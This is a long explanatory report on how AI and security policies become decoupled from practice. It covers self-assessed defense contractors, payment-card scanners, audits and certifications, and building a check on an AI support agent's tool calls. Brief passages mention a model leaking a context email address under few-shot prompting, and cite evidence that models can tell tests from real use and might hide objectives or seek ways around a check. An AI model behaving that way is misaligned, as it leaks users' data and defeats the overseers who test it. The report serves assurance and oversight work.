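Legislators may also accept a company's own assessment from the start. Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that the EU's AI Act allows the providers of some high-risk systems to assess their own conformity through internal control. Those who demand a practice do not always expect much from it. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) dispute the usual assumption that policymakers want organizations to take seriously the practices they promote.

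### The price of a document and the price of a control

A customer might ask the example company for an AI policy before signing a contract, an insurer before setting a premium, and a regulator during an inquiry. The board may want one before it approves more agents. The same ten-page document could satisfy all of them. To find out whether the company blocks forbidden emails, they would need access to its systems and someone able to test them.

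The document also takes much less work than the control. Suppose that writing the policy takes 20 working days and connecting one agent to the mail check takes three. Connecting 10 agents takes 30 days and connecting 200 takes 600, while the policy still takes 20. The check also needs maintenance and will sometimes block a legitimate email. If customers and insurers treat the company equally well with or without the check, the company's only reason to add it is to prevent harm, some of which would fall on other people.

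The practices employees report most often also tend to take less work. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs about generative AI. About 47% had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, and 43% had taken training in responsible AI. Only 25% had audited the tools, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The study also interviewed 25 product managers, one of whom worried that nobody was tracking or auditing the AI products colleagues released, but said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

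### A model of minimum compliance

Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of this imbalance. It draws on economic theories of signaling, in which people judge what they can't see by something they can. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, a company that uses it in its own work. A regulator can penalize the vendor for harm, but only when someone has produced usable evidence.

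The vendor moves first and chooses two things: auditability *t*, or how easily others can check the system, and mitigation *e*, or how much it reduces the risk of harm. The deployer buys only if *t* reaches a fixed minimum, then chooses how much monitoring *m* to do. If the risk without mitigation is θ, the probability of harm is θ − *e*, and it can't fall below zero. The probability of evidence is

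p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring help to reveal problems. The vendor's expected penalty is proportional to

(θ − e) × (p + Δ)

where Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits. Auditability, mitigation and monitoring all cost money, and each costs more per unit as it increases.

A vendor gains no sales by exceeding the deployer's minimum for auditability. Extra auditability costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor stops exactly at the minimum. It also mitigates risks only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. Monitoring by the deployer would raise those penalties, but it is worth paying for only if the deployer can act on what it finds, for example by threatening to leave. The harder it is to switch vendors, the weaker that threat is and the less the deployer monitors. Burnat and Davidson call the result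 "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but mitigates less than would be best for society.

In the worked example, the initial risk is 0.6, the required auditability is 0.2, and the level of mitigation that is best for society would remove the risk entirely. The vendor is equally auditable in all three settings.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
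|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is cheap | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is cheap and auditors are strong | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last row includes both reforms, but the audits alone are enough to make the vendor remove the risk. Burnat and Davidson calculate that, with these numbers, an audit strength of about 0.42 would lead the vendor to remove all the risk at any switching cost.

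In this model, auditability helps people find evidence, so it is worth more than a typical written policy. A vendor could meet the deployer's requirement with a document that reveals nothing about how the system behaves, but α would then be zero. With that value, the equations for the first row give a probability of harm of about 0.51, compared with 0.37 in the table and 0.60 if the vendor did nothing.

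The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. Burnat and Davidson propose ways to test its predictions, including that companies more dependent on one vendor will monitor it less. The model leaves out overestimation because it assumes the deployer sees how much the vendor has mitigated before buying. It explains how weak protection can persist when everyone understands the situation, but not why organizations falsely believe their protection is strong.

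### What AI companies did after promising the White House

Burnat and Davidson cite one study of real companies as consistent with their model. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator.

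Companies met 53.3% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, had the lowest average under both figures the study reports for it, 17% and 22.9%. The figures differ apparently because Palantir counts as 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

The four indicators for sharing information come closest to showing the pattern that Meyer and Rowan described. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the activity that membership was supposed to support was much less common. Nine shared information with other companies beyond what they published. Seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information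 with the government.

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. It may have done the work without publishing anything, and it may have had good security reasons to say nothing about model weights. But a company that publishes nothing does break the commitment to report publicly on its models' abilities, limits and risks. Companies met 64% of the indicators for that commitment on average, so more than a third of the promised reporting was missing, unless the researchers overlooked documents.

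The companies supplied the evidence for their own scores, so a high score doesn't prove good practice either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for marking AI-made images and audio was 92.2%, but it was raised by companies that made no such models, most of which got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

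The scoring also required judgment. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 75.6% of them before the team settled the rest. They would have agreed on about half if they had each awarded the same share of points at random, so the commitments' vague wording left room for disagreement.

The scores stop at December 2024, so they can't show how well the companies keep their commitments now. The US government has since rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but it did not undo the voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office powers to demand information and evaluate models, so the office need not depend on what companies choose to publish.

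### Can more rules reduce control?

In decoupling theory, an unused rule leaves the work roughly unchanged. Frimpong (2026) goes further in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* and proposes that adding rules and committees can reduce an organization's control over its AI.

The first four of Frimpong's six propositions describe how this might happen. Regulatory pressure leads organizations to spread authority over more departments, so nobody clearly has the power to decide. It also produces bodies that look impressive but can't intervene, such as an ethics committee without a veto. Reliance on outside AI suppliers leaves the organization responsible for systems it doesn't control. Layers of procedure slow people down when they need to act. If the example company's legal, compliance and security teams must all consent before it can suspend the support agent, and they take two hours each, one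 after another, the agent can keep leaking for six hours.

The fifth proposition is that organizations with many formal structures but little concentrated authority are more likely to suffer this inversion. The sixth is that the effect is stronger where AI is complex, suppliers are powerful and internal authority is weak.

Frimpong presents these as propositions for future research and tests none of them. The one about procedure would be fairly easy to test by measuring how long companies take to stop an agent before and after they add a layer of approval. The fifth is harder to test because Frimpong identifies inversion by a combination of many formal structures and weak authority, which is also its supposed cause. Dependence on suppliers doesn't necessarily result from regulation, since a company with no AI rules can also depend on a vendor. Any test would also have to account for regulators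 paying most attention to organizations whose AI is hardest to control.

### From symbol to sincere belief

A company may adopt a policy mainly for outsiders, but its own staff read it too. The lawyer who wrote the rule about customer data knows that nobody had built an email check to enforce it at the time. An engineer who joins a year later finds a policy, a training course and a committee, and may reasonably assume that a check exists. When the engineer tells the sales team that the company blocks emails that break the rule, and the sales team tells a customer, both believe what they are saying.

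Smith and colleagues found that some product managers they interviewed, usually at larger and more specialized organizations, had done little about responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One described the many teams and the bureaucracy involved before a product reaches the market, and said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". With only 25 interviews, the study can't show how common this is, but it does show how a long approval process can reassure someone who hasn't seen what the other teams checked.

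*The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) examines a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices had become widespread. The firm had a compliance program but had separated it from its core business. MacLean and Behnam concluded that this created a "legitimacy facade" that allowed the misconduct to become established in the firm, which eventually lost its legitimacy with outsiders. This was a single case, chosen after things had gone wrong, so it shows how a symbolic program can do harm but not how often this happens.

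Other employees can tell that such programs do not change the work. MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, surveyed 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries and linked ethics programs that were decoupled from daily work to cynicism and unethical behavior among employees. Compliance officers also see and feel much doubt about the legitimacy of their work, according to research by Linda Trevino and colleagues described in NYU's *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?* The false belief is therefore probably strongest among people, often senior managers and board members, who know that the program exists but rarely see it in use.

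### When the rule comes first and the practice follows

A company that adopts a rule it doesn't yet follow may still be taking a step towards following it. Lars Thøger Christensen and colleagues defended what they called aspirational talk in a 2013 essay on corporate social responsibility. They argued that when a company announces ideals it hasn't reached, people inside and outside the company can hold it to its words, which can change what it does.

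Written rules help critics in the same way. Wang and colleagues could score the 16 companies only because the companies had made commitments. Inside a company, if a policy lists an owner for each agent, the security team knows whom to call when an agent misbehaves, even if the company has not yet built any technical controls.

Two studies from 2010 followed rules that organizations adopted as formalities and later put into practice. András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal procedure for allocating money but at first didn't follow it. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who could run the procedure. They believed in it, and as their influence grew, the agency began to use it. Tim Hallett studied an American elementary school where teachers had long worked with little supervision. When a new principal began enforcing accountability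 rules in the classroom, the rules changed the work but also caused turmoil among the teachers.

In both cases, someone with authority wanted the rule to work. Smith and colleagues reviewed earlier research and similarly concluded that reconnecting a policy with practice usually takes either outside pressure, such as regulation, audits and public scrutiny, or commitment from senior management. Langevoort (2016) argues that good corporate compliance depends on outside pressure in the form of a strong public voice to counter firms' own beliefs about how they succeed.

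Smith and colleagues' survey also offers some support for written rules. Respondents whose organizations had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each responsible practice the survey covered, with odds ratios ranging from 2.20 for auditing tools to 14.44 for adversarial testing. If 5% of respondents without a policy had done adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 43% of those with one had done it, which is roughly nine times the share rather than fourteen. A difference that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that policies are usually empty.

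The survey can't show that the policies caused the practices, because a company that takes AI risks seriously may both write a policy and test its systems, and all the answers were self-reported. Respondents with clear incentives were also more likely to report the more demanding work of audits, bias testing and adversarial testing, but there was no reliable link between incentives and simpler steps such as protecting private data. A policy alone may be enough to get employees to keep private data out of a chatbot, but testing an agent takes time that their managers have to give them.

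The example company could make its rule more likely to take hold by stating who will build the mail check, the deadline for building it, and how many agents it must cover by then. If only half of those agents are connected by the deadline, the board can see that the company missed its target and ask the person responsible why.

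## What happens when declared security controls are tested

Surveys compare what people believe with what they say their organizations do, so both figures are self-reported. Governments and researchers have also checked companies' security claims by testing or inspecting their controls, mostly under rules that predate AI agents. These checks come closer to measuring overestimation because they compare the claims with independent findings.

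### Defense contractors that scored themselves

Many US defense contractors hold government information that is sensitive but not classified. They must meet 110 security requirements in NIST's SP 800-171, and for years most of them graded themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm the gap could cause. Deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

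In January 2021, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 for its security controls. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142, which is 252 points below the maximum on a 313-point scale. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts in the 2025 settlement, and the whistleblower who had sued it received $851,000.

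The settlement does not establish what MORSECORP's managers believed when they reported the score of 104. They knew by July 2022 at the latest that it was too high, but the Department of Defense's database continued to show 104 for another eleven months. During that period, only the department was still overestimating the company's security.

Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* adds that MORSECORP had failed to implement 78% of the required measures, and that the settlement does not indicate any breach. Anyone who judged the company by its known incidents would have had no reason to doubt its reported score of 104.

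An even larger gap became public in June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, and that government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* alleges failures from May 2021 onwards, so the gap may not be due to controls deteriorating after the self-assessment. LOGZONE settled without admitting liability, paying back about three-quarters of the roughly $682,000 it had received under the two contracts.

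Both cases became public because the government suspected fraud, so they are probably far worse than average. But broader reviews also found many failures. The DoD Inspector General (2019) found deficiencies at nine contractors in controls as basic as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Its later audit of research contractors found that five did not control the use of removable media such as USB drives, and four left unused accounts open for long periods. The Inspector General blamed contracting officers, who had not verified whether the contractors complied.

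The department also has its own assessors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the center, said that only 25% of the companies the center had assessed complied with SP 800-171, according to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*. This is the nearest official figure to a rate of overestimation, but it measures only compliance. A contractor that reported a score of 60 and received 60 from the assessors would be non-compliant without having overestimated its security. To find out how often companies overestimate, the department would have to compare each company's own score with the assessors' score for the same systems at about the same time.

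The sample was also not random, because the center gave priority to critical programs, known threats and requests from the department's leaders. It assessed the largest contractors, which can afford big security teams, so the rate among small suppliers could well be worse.

*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022), by two of the center's assessors, lists the ten requirements that companies most often failed to meet. The first two are government-validated encryption and multifactor authentication. Seven of the other eight concern finding out what is wrong: correcting system flaws, assessing risk, scanning for vulnerabilities, updating which events the company logs, raising an alert when logging fails, reviewing the logs, and testing the response to incidents. A company without these controls is less likely to discover that its other controls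 have failed, so its score may be too high even if no one lied.

A low score can also exaggerate the danger. For example, a contractor fails the encryption requirement if it encrypts its data with software that an approved laboratory has not validated, even if the encryption itself is sound.

### Why the government wanted outside assessors

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a confidence level of "Low" to any score a contractor produces itself. DIBCAC (2020) describes two more demanding reviews by government staff. In a medium assessment, the staff read the contractor's documents and discuss them with the contractor. In a high assessment, they also watch the contractor's employees demonstrate that the controls work.

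Ellis told Federal News Network that inaccurate self-reports gave "a false sense of security" to the companies as well as to the government. In 2019 the Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it said was meant to move away from letting companies vouch for themselves. Under the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), companies with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Most of those handling sensitive defense information would hire an accredited assessor every three years, and government staff would assess the most critical companies.

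Outside assessment at this scale is slow and expensive. The department estimated that about 8,350 medium and large companies would need an accredited assessor, but it expected only 135 assessments in the first year and 673 in the second. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, gives estimated costs of $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment. It also found that the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) warned that without an effective authorization process, the department could not be sure that the assessors were qualified.

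In July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments mandatory from November. It said it would rely on self-assessments and selected government reviews in the meantime, and that contractors still had to protect the data. More than half of the about 1,100 responses it received supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many objected to the burden on small businesses. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October, but for now most contractors are again assessing their own compliance.

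Contractors have become less sure of their self-reported scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells them compliance services. The average score rose from +33 to +51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. The survey took place in May, before the suspension, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November. Some companies may have realized while preparing for them that their scores were too generous.

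Even the self-reported average is too low to pass. CMMC requires at least 80% of the maximum, or 88 points, for a conditional certificate.

The contractors' failures are mostly policy-practice decoupling: SP 800-171 told them what to do, their contracts repeated it, and many did not do it.

### Payment cards: weak scanners and incomplete standards

Online shops that accept payment cards must comply with the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Many prove part of their compliance by hiring an approved company to scan their websites for vulnerabilities. Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested both the scanners and the shops in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019).

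To test the scanners, researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart, with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off. They then bought scans from approved companies and compared the results with the faults they had planted. None of the six scanners fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and shops that still had major vulnerabilities received certificates.

This design has an advantage over the contractor reviews, in which two assessors could disagree about a real company and either might be wrong. Here the researchers knew in advance which faults had been planted in the shop, so they could be sure a scanner was wrong if it passed the shop despite a fault that the guidelines require it to catch.

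Rahaman and colleagues then wrote their own scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. Of these, 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The figure counts a site with one violation the same as a site with ten, and not every violation would let a thief reach card numbers. But the scanner probably missed some violations, because it ran only light tests to avoid disrupting real businesses.

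The shops' failures are another case of policy-practice decoupling, but here the checker had also failed to follow its rules. A shop owner who paid for a scan, fixed everything in the report and received a certificate had good reason to feel protected. Unlike MORSECORP, the owner had not graded their own security. An outside check avoids the overestimation that comes from self-grading, but it can still leave an organization overconfident if nobody tests the checker.

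A company can also follow every rule and remain exposed. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues did a line-by-line review of three US standards, which cover federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They looked for what could still go wrong in an organization that complied perfectly, and found 148 security issues of varying severity.

To check whether the flaws mattered in practice, the researchers asked experts at organizations that used the standards to assess 49 of the 148 issues. The experts confirmed that 36 (73%) were present in their own organizations, said that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere, and rejected only three. They did not assess the other 99 issues, so the 73% can't be applied to all 148. The study also counts issues rather than attacks, so it can't measure how much harm the flaws cause.

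This is means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a rule but it doesn't produce the intended result. The experts also confirmed that organizations commonly use such standards as literal checklists, which makes the flaws more dangerous. An organization could get a perfect audit score and still have them, because the auditor works from the same list. Stevens and colleagues tried to report their findings to the bodies behind the standards but found no clear process for doing so.

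### Hospitals that bought security and employees who took training

The studies so far compare what organizations claim with what a check found, but they don't show whether shallow adoption leads to more breaches. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), by Corey Angst and colleagues, examined that question using records on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups. The researchers interpreted one group as symbolic adopters, which take up a practice mainly for appearances, and the other as substantive adopters, which build it into their work.

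Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more at substantive adopters than at symbolic ones, and even at substantive adopters the benefits took time to appear. A hospital manager would therefore have learned little about the hospital's protection by counting the security products it had bought.

However, the researchers inferred symbolic adoption from traits such as a hospital's age, size, ownership and religious affiliation, without observing anyone using the technology. Small or old hospitals may have suffered more breaches for other reasons, such as a shortage of specialists. Hospitals also differ in how many of their breaches they discover. The results are consistent with policy-practice decoupling, but they don't prove that it caused the breaches.

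A randomized experiment gives stronger evidence about a single control, training employees to recognize fraudulent emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned which employees received training after clicking a bad link and what kind of training it was.

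The failure rate of trained employees was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained ones. How recently people had completed the mandatory yearly course was not significantly related to how likely they were to fail. Employees were assigned to groups at random, so differences in how careful they were can't explain the small effect of training after a click.

The wording of the fake email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. An organization that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could report that its click rate had fallen by more than 90%, even if its employees had learned nothing.

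Phishing training is an example of means-ends decoupling. The organization trained people and could have proved it to an auditor, but the training hardly reduced the danger. This may be partly because most people spent little time on the material. Employees who completed an interactive version were about 19% less likely to fail a later phishing test, which suggests that better training could help. But employees chose whether to finish it, and careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid a bad link.

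### What auditors examine

Whether an audit would catch such failures depends on what the auditor examines. Auditors generally read documents, interview staff, inspect samples of records and test controls directly. The company in the earlier example forbids its support agent to email customer data outside the company and enforces this with a mail check. An auditor there could read the policy and the check's settings, ask the engineer who runs the check how it works, inspect a sample of past emails, or try to send a forbidden spreadsheet.

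Documents and interviews can reveal a control that nobody built, or a poor design that someone wrote down. They are less good at revealing a control that stopped running. Samples are better at that, but they can miss rare failures. If the check failed to run on 5% of emails, scattered at random, and the auditor inspected 25 of them, the chance of seeing no failure would be

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

or 28%. With 60 emails it would be about 5%. The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list. If the company exports only the emails that went through the check, even a sample of thousands will contain none that bypassed it.

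A company and its auditor agree in advance which systems an audit covers, so an agent that neither of them knows about can't be included. A customer may therefore read a report that is accurate about everything it covers and still learn little about the agent that leaks their data.

### What four kinds of assurance would reveal about an agent

Customers often ask software companies for a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for matters such as confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and describes each test and any exceptions. The company chooses its controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet general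 criteria. If the company does not list a control, such as a mail check, the auditor may never test it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. An accredited body certifies that an organization has a working system for setting AI policies, assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. Auditors read documents, interview people and check records for evidence that the organization does these things, and they return every year. They do not have to test the organization's agents by attacking them. The certificate could therefore show that the company has a process for noticing that the mail check needs to open attachments, but not whether the check actually opens them.

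AIUC-1, the certification standard for agents, adds technical tests of the agent itself, which testers must repeat at least every quarter. One of its controls requires the company to prevent leaks of personal data. These tests come closest to checking whether the agent follows the company's rule, because testers try to make the agent break it.

The table compares how likely each kind of assurance is to reveal three faults, assuming the auditors are competent and the company has listed the mail check among its controls.

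| Assurance | The check doesn't open attachments | The check was off for one month | An unlisted agent sends customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Possibly, if the auditor asks about attachments | Only if it was off on the audit date | Unlikely |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Possibly, for the same reason | Probably, if the month falls in the period and the sample includes it | Unlikely |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the auditor looks into this risk | Possibly, through records of incidents or reviews | Possibly, if the auditor questions how the company finds its agents |
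| AIUC-1 technical tests | Yes, if a tester tries an attachment | Only if a test takes place that month | Unlikely |

No row is best in every column. A Type 2 report is more likely than a quarterly test to reveal that someone switched the check off between tests, but less likely to reveal that the check never worked on spreadsheets. None of the four would reliably find the unlisted agent.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try, and stopping too early can make protection look perfect. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed an email address placed in its context (the text it was working from) in 0% of trials when it had no example of such a disclosure to imitate, 51% when it had one example, and 84% when it had three.

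Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, which sells AI audits. The model is several generations old, so the percentages don't measure how current agents perform, but they show why a customer needs to know what the testers tried. Eticas grades the model by its worst result because an average of 45% would hide that the model resisted only the easiest attempt.

### Evidence that certification helps

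The strongest evidence in favor of certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malicious software. For the ordinary certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems.

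The government cites insurance data in which organizations with the controls made 92% fewer claims than those without. Claims are better evidence than an organization's confidence in its controls, because the organization has a financial reason to report a loss and the insurer has a reason to investigate it. But organizations choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may have been more careful to begin with.

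Suppose careful organizations make 1 insurance claim per 100 policies each year and careless ones make 5, whether or not they are certified. If all certified organizations are careful but only 10% of the others are, the others will average 4.6 claims. The certified group will make 78% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect.

For selection to explain the whole 92%, however, certified organizations would need to have been 12.5 times less likely to make a claim even without the controls. Carefulness alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, although differences in size, industry or insurance terms could add to it. The controls probably prevent some claims, but the 92% likely overstates how many.

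Much of the government's 2024 impact evaluation of the scheme relies on what certified organizations said in surveys and interviews, so it does not settle whether the controls work. Most of these organizations thought the controls protected them, but most respondents in the surveys of agent security thought the same of their own controls. Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University avoided the selection problem by examining the controls themselves. They found that the controls stopped or weakened the large majority of the attacks they considered, which come over the internet and use widely available tools.

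Ellis said that government reviews had also improved defense contractors' security, and mentioned one company whose score rose from around −200 to the mid-double digits. One company proves little, but its improvement illustrates how an assessment can give a company a list of things to fix and a reason to fix them.

Cyber Essentials differs from the weaker cases in ways that may explain its better results. Its controls are few and specific, and they address common attacks that work in similar ways. An organization can also check most of the controls without much judgment, for example by confirming that a computer has the latest security update.

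### What carries over to AI agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, but some of their results depend on incentives that have little to do with the technology. A company that would lose a contract by admitting a weakness has a reason to grade itself generously, whether the weakness concerns passwords or agents. AI law also relies heavily on companies' own accounts. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required outside determinations of safety. Its successor, SB-53, requires disclosure and incident reporting instead.

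Results about ordinary software also apply where ordinary software enforces the rule. The mail check is a filter that works the same way whether or not an AI model wrote the message. Testers can test it by planting forbidden messages, much as Rahaman and colleagues planted faults in BuggyCart.

Tests of the agent's own behavior are harder to interpret than tests of a filter. Seth and Sankarapu cite evidence that AI models can distinguish tests from real use, which a filter can't do. They argue that a model hiding an objective during a test would leave the same record as a model with no such objective, so good behavior can't prove that the objective is absent. They accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a system has a particular ability. For example, a tester can check whether the support agent attached customer data to an email by looking at the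 email. It is much harder to test whether the agent would look for a way around the mail check if it had a strong reason to.

Employees in the phishing study ignored the training because they were busy or bored. Those explanations don't fit a model that processes its instructions every time it runs, so the study doesn't show that written instructions will also do little for agents. Models disregard instructions for other reasons, and only tests on models can show how often.

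The success of Cyber Essentials is also a poor guide to how well AI policies protect a company. Its controls mainly keep outsiders from breaking in, but the support agent already has permission to read the customer database and send mail. A company could install every update and configure every firewall correctly, and its agent could still email the spreadsheet to the supplier.

Agents also change faster than the systems in these studies. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, with a yearly statement from its holder that it still complies, and the Pentagon's chief information officer wants the program to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. If the company gives its support agent a new model in March, its February tests of the agent's behavior no longer apply to the agent it is running. The February test of the mail check remains valid until someone changes the check or the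 route the agent's mail takes.

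## How a written rule becomes, or fails to become, a limit on an agent's actions

The example company's rule, "agents may not send customer data outside the company", is clear enough for an employee but not for software. Before engineers can build a check to enforce it, someone has to decide what counts as customer data, which tools can send it, what the check must keep track of, where it runs, and what it does when it finds a violation.

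### Translating the rule

Customer data could mean everything in the customer database or only information that identifies a person. The agent may tell a supplier that 43 customers received a faulty part only under the narrower definition. Under either definition, the software needs a way to recognize the data. A filter can search messages for patterns such as account numbers, but it may miss the same information when it is worded differently. Alternatively, the company can label its data sources and have the software record which ones the agent has opened. This works even if the data is in an attachment that the software can't read.

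Calendar invitations and shared folders, like email, can send data to people outside the company. If the company lists the tools that can send data and checks only those, any tool it forgets will go unchecked. If it lists the tools that can't send data and checks all the others, forgetting one will cause needless blocks, which someone will probably notice.

The check must also keep a record of what the agent has read, because an email to a supplier is harmless if the agent has read no customer records. That record must last as long as the agent's own memory. If the agent keeps notes from Monday's task, Monday's data could appear in an email on Tuesday.

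The check has to sit between the agent and its tools, so that every call passes through it. When it finds a violation, it can block the call, hold it for a person to review, or only log it. The company must also decide what happens when the check fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that blocking every call is the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee.

One version of the check looks like this:

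```
after each tool result:
    if the source is labelled "customer data":
        add the customers in the result to customers_read

before each tool call:
    if customers_read is unavailable:            block
    if the tool is listed as internal-only:      allow
    if every recipient is inside the company:    allow
    if customers_read is empty:                  allow
    if the only customer in customers_read
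       is also the only recipient:               allow
    otherwise:                                   block, log, alert the agent's owner
```

This check stops the supplier's spreadsheet, because the agent read many customers' records before writing to someone else. It also lets the agent send a customer the details of their own order.

But the check sometimes blocks legitimate emails. Suppose two customers are called Maria Silva. The agent opens both accounts to find the right one, then emails the right customer about her own order. The check blocks the email because it tracks which accounts the agent opened, not whose details are in the message.

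It also misses some violations. Suppose an employee exported a list of customers to a shared folder and nobody labelled the file. If the agent finds the list there and emails it to the supplier, customers_read is empty, so the email goes out.

A company can have an AI model translate its written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, but the checks need testing. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tried this with the customer service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer because they could not work as written. One rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before taking any action, so it blocked the tools the agent needed to verify identity. Another rule, from a separate development test, was well formed but blocked 95.9% of the calls it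 governed in runs where the agent had done its task correctly.

Employees would soon complain about a rule that blocks nearly everything, but not about one that is too weak, so the company could go on believing for years that the weak rule works.

### Four places to put the rule

The company could put its rule in a document for staff, in the agent's instructions, in the permissions it sets at deployment, or in a check on each action. The table shows what would happen in each case to a forbidden email and a legitimate one.

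| Where the rule is | Spreadsheet to the supplier | Order details to the customer | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document for staff | Goes out unless an employee steps in | Goes out | Whether the people who set up the agent apply the rule |
| Agent's instructions | Varies by model and task | Usually goes out | Whether the model follows the rule |
| Permissions (no external mail) | Blocked | Blocked | Whether the permissions stay in place |
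| Check on each action | Blocked | Goes out | Whether the labels, tool list and check all work |

Only the check can allow the permitted email and block the forbidden one whatever the model decides. But it depends on more parts than a permission does. If an agent writes only internal reports, the company can deny it access to external email without labelling any data. A check on each action is worth the extra work when an agent needs a tool for permitted purposes but could also use it for forbidden ones.

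The four can also work together. Instructions reduce the number of violations an agent attempts, and permissions remove whole types of action, so the check has fewer cases to get right.

### What a trustworthy check requires

The idea of checking every action is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, but worried that a malicious user might read other people's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a solution called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data or a program against a list of what that user may do.

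Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can remove the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to be just as trustworthy.
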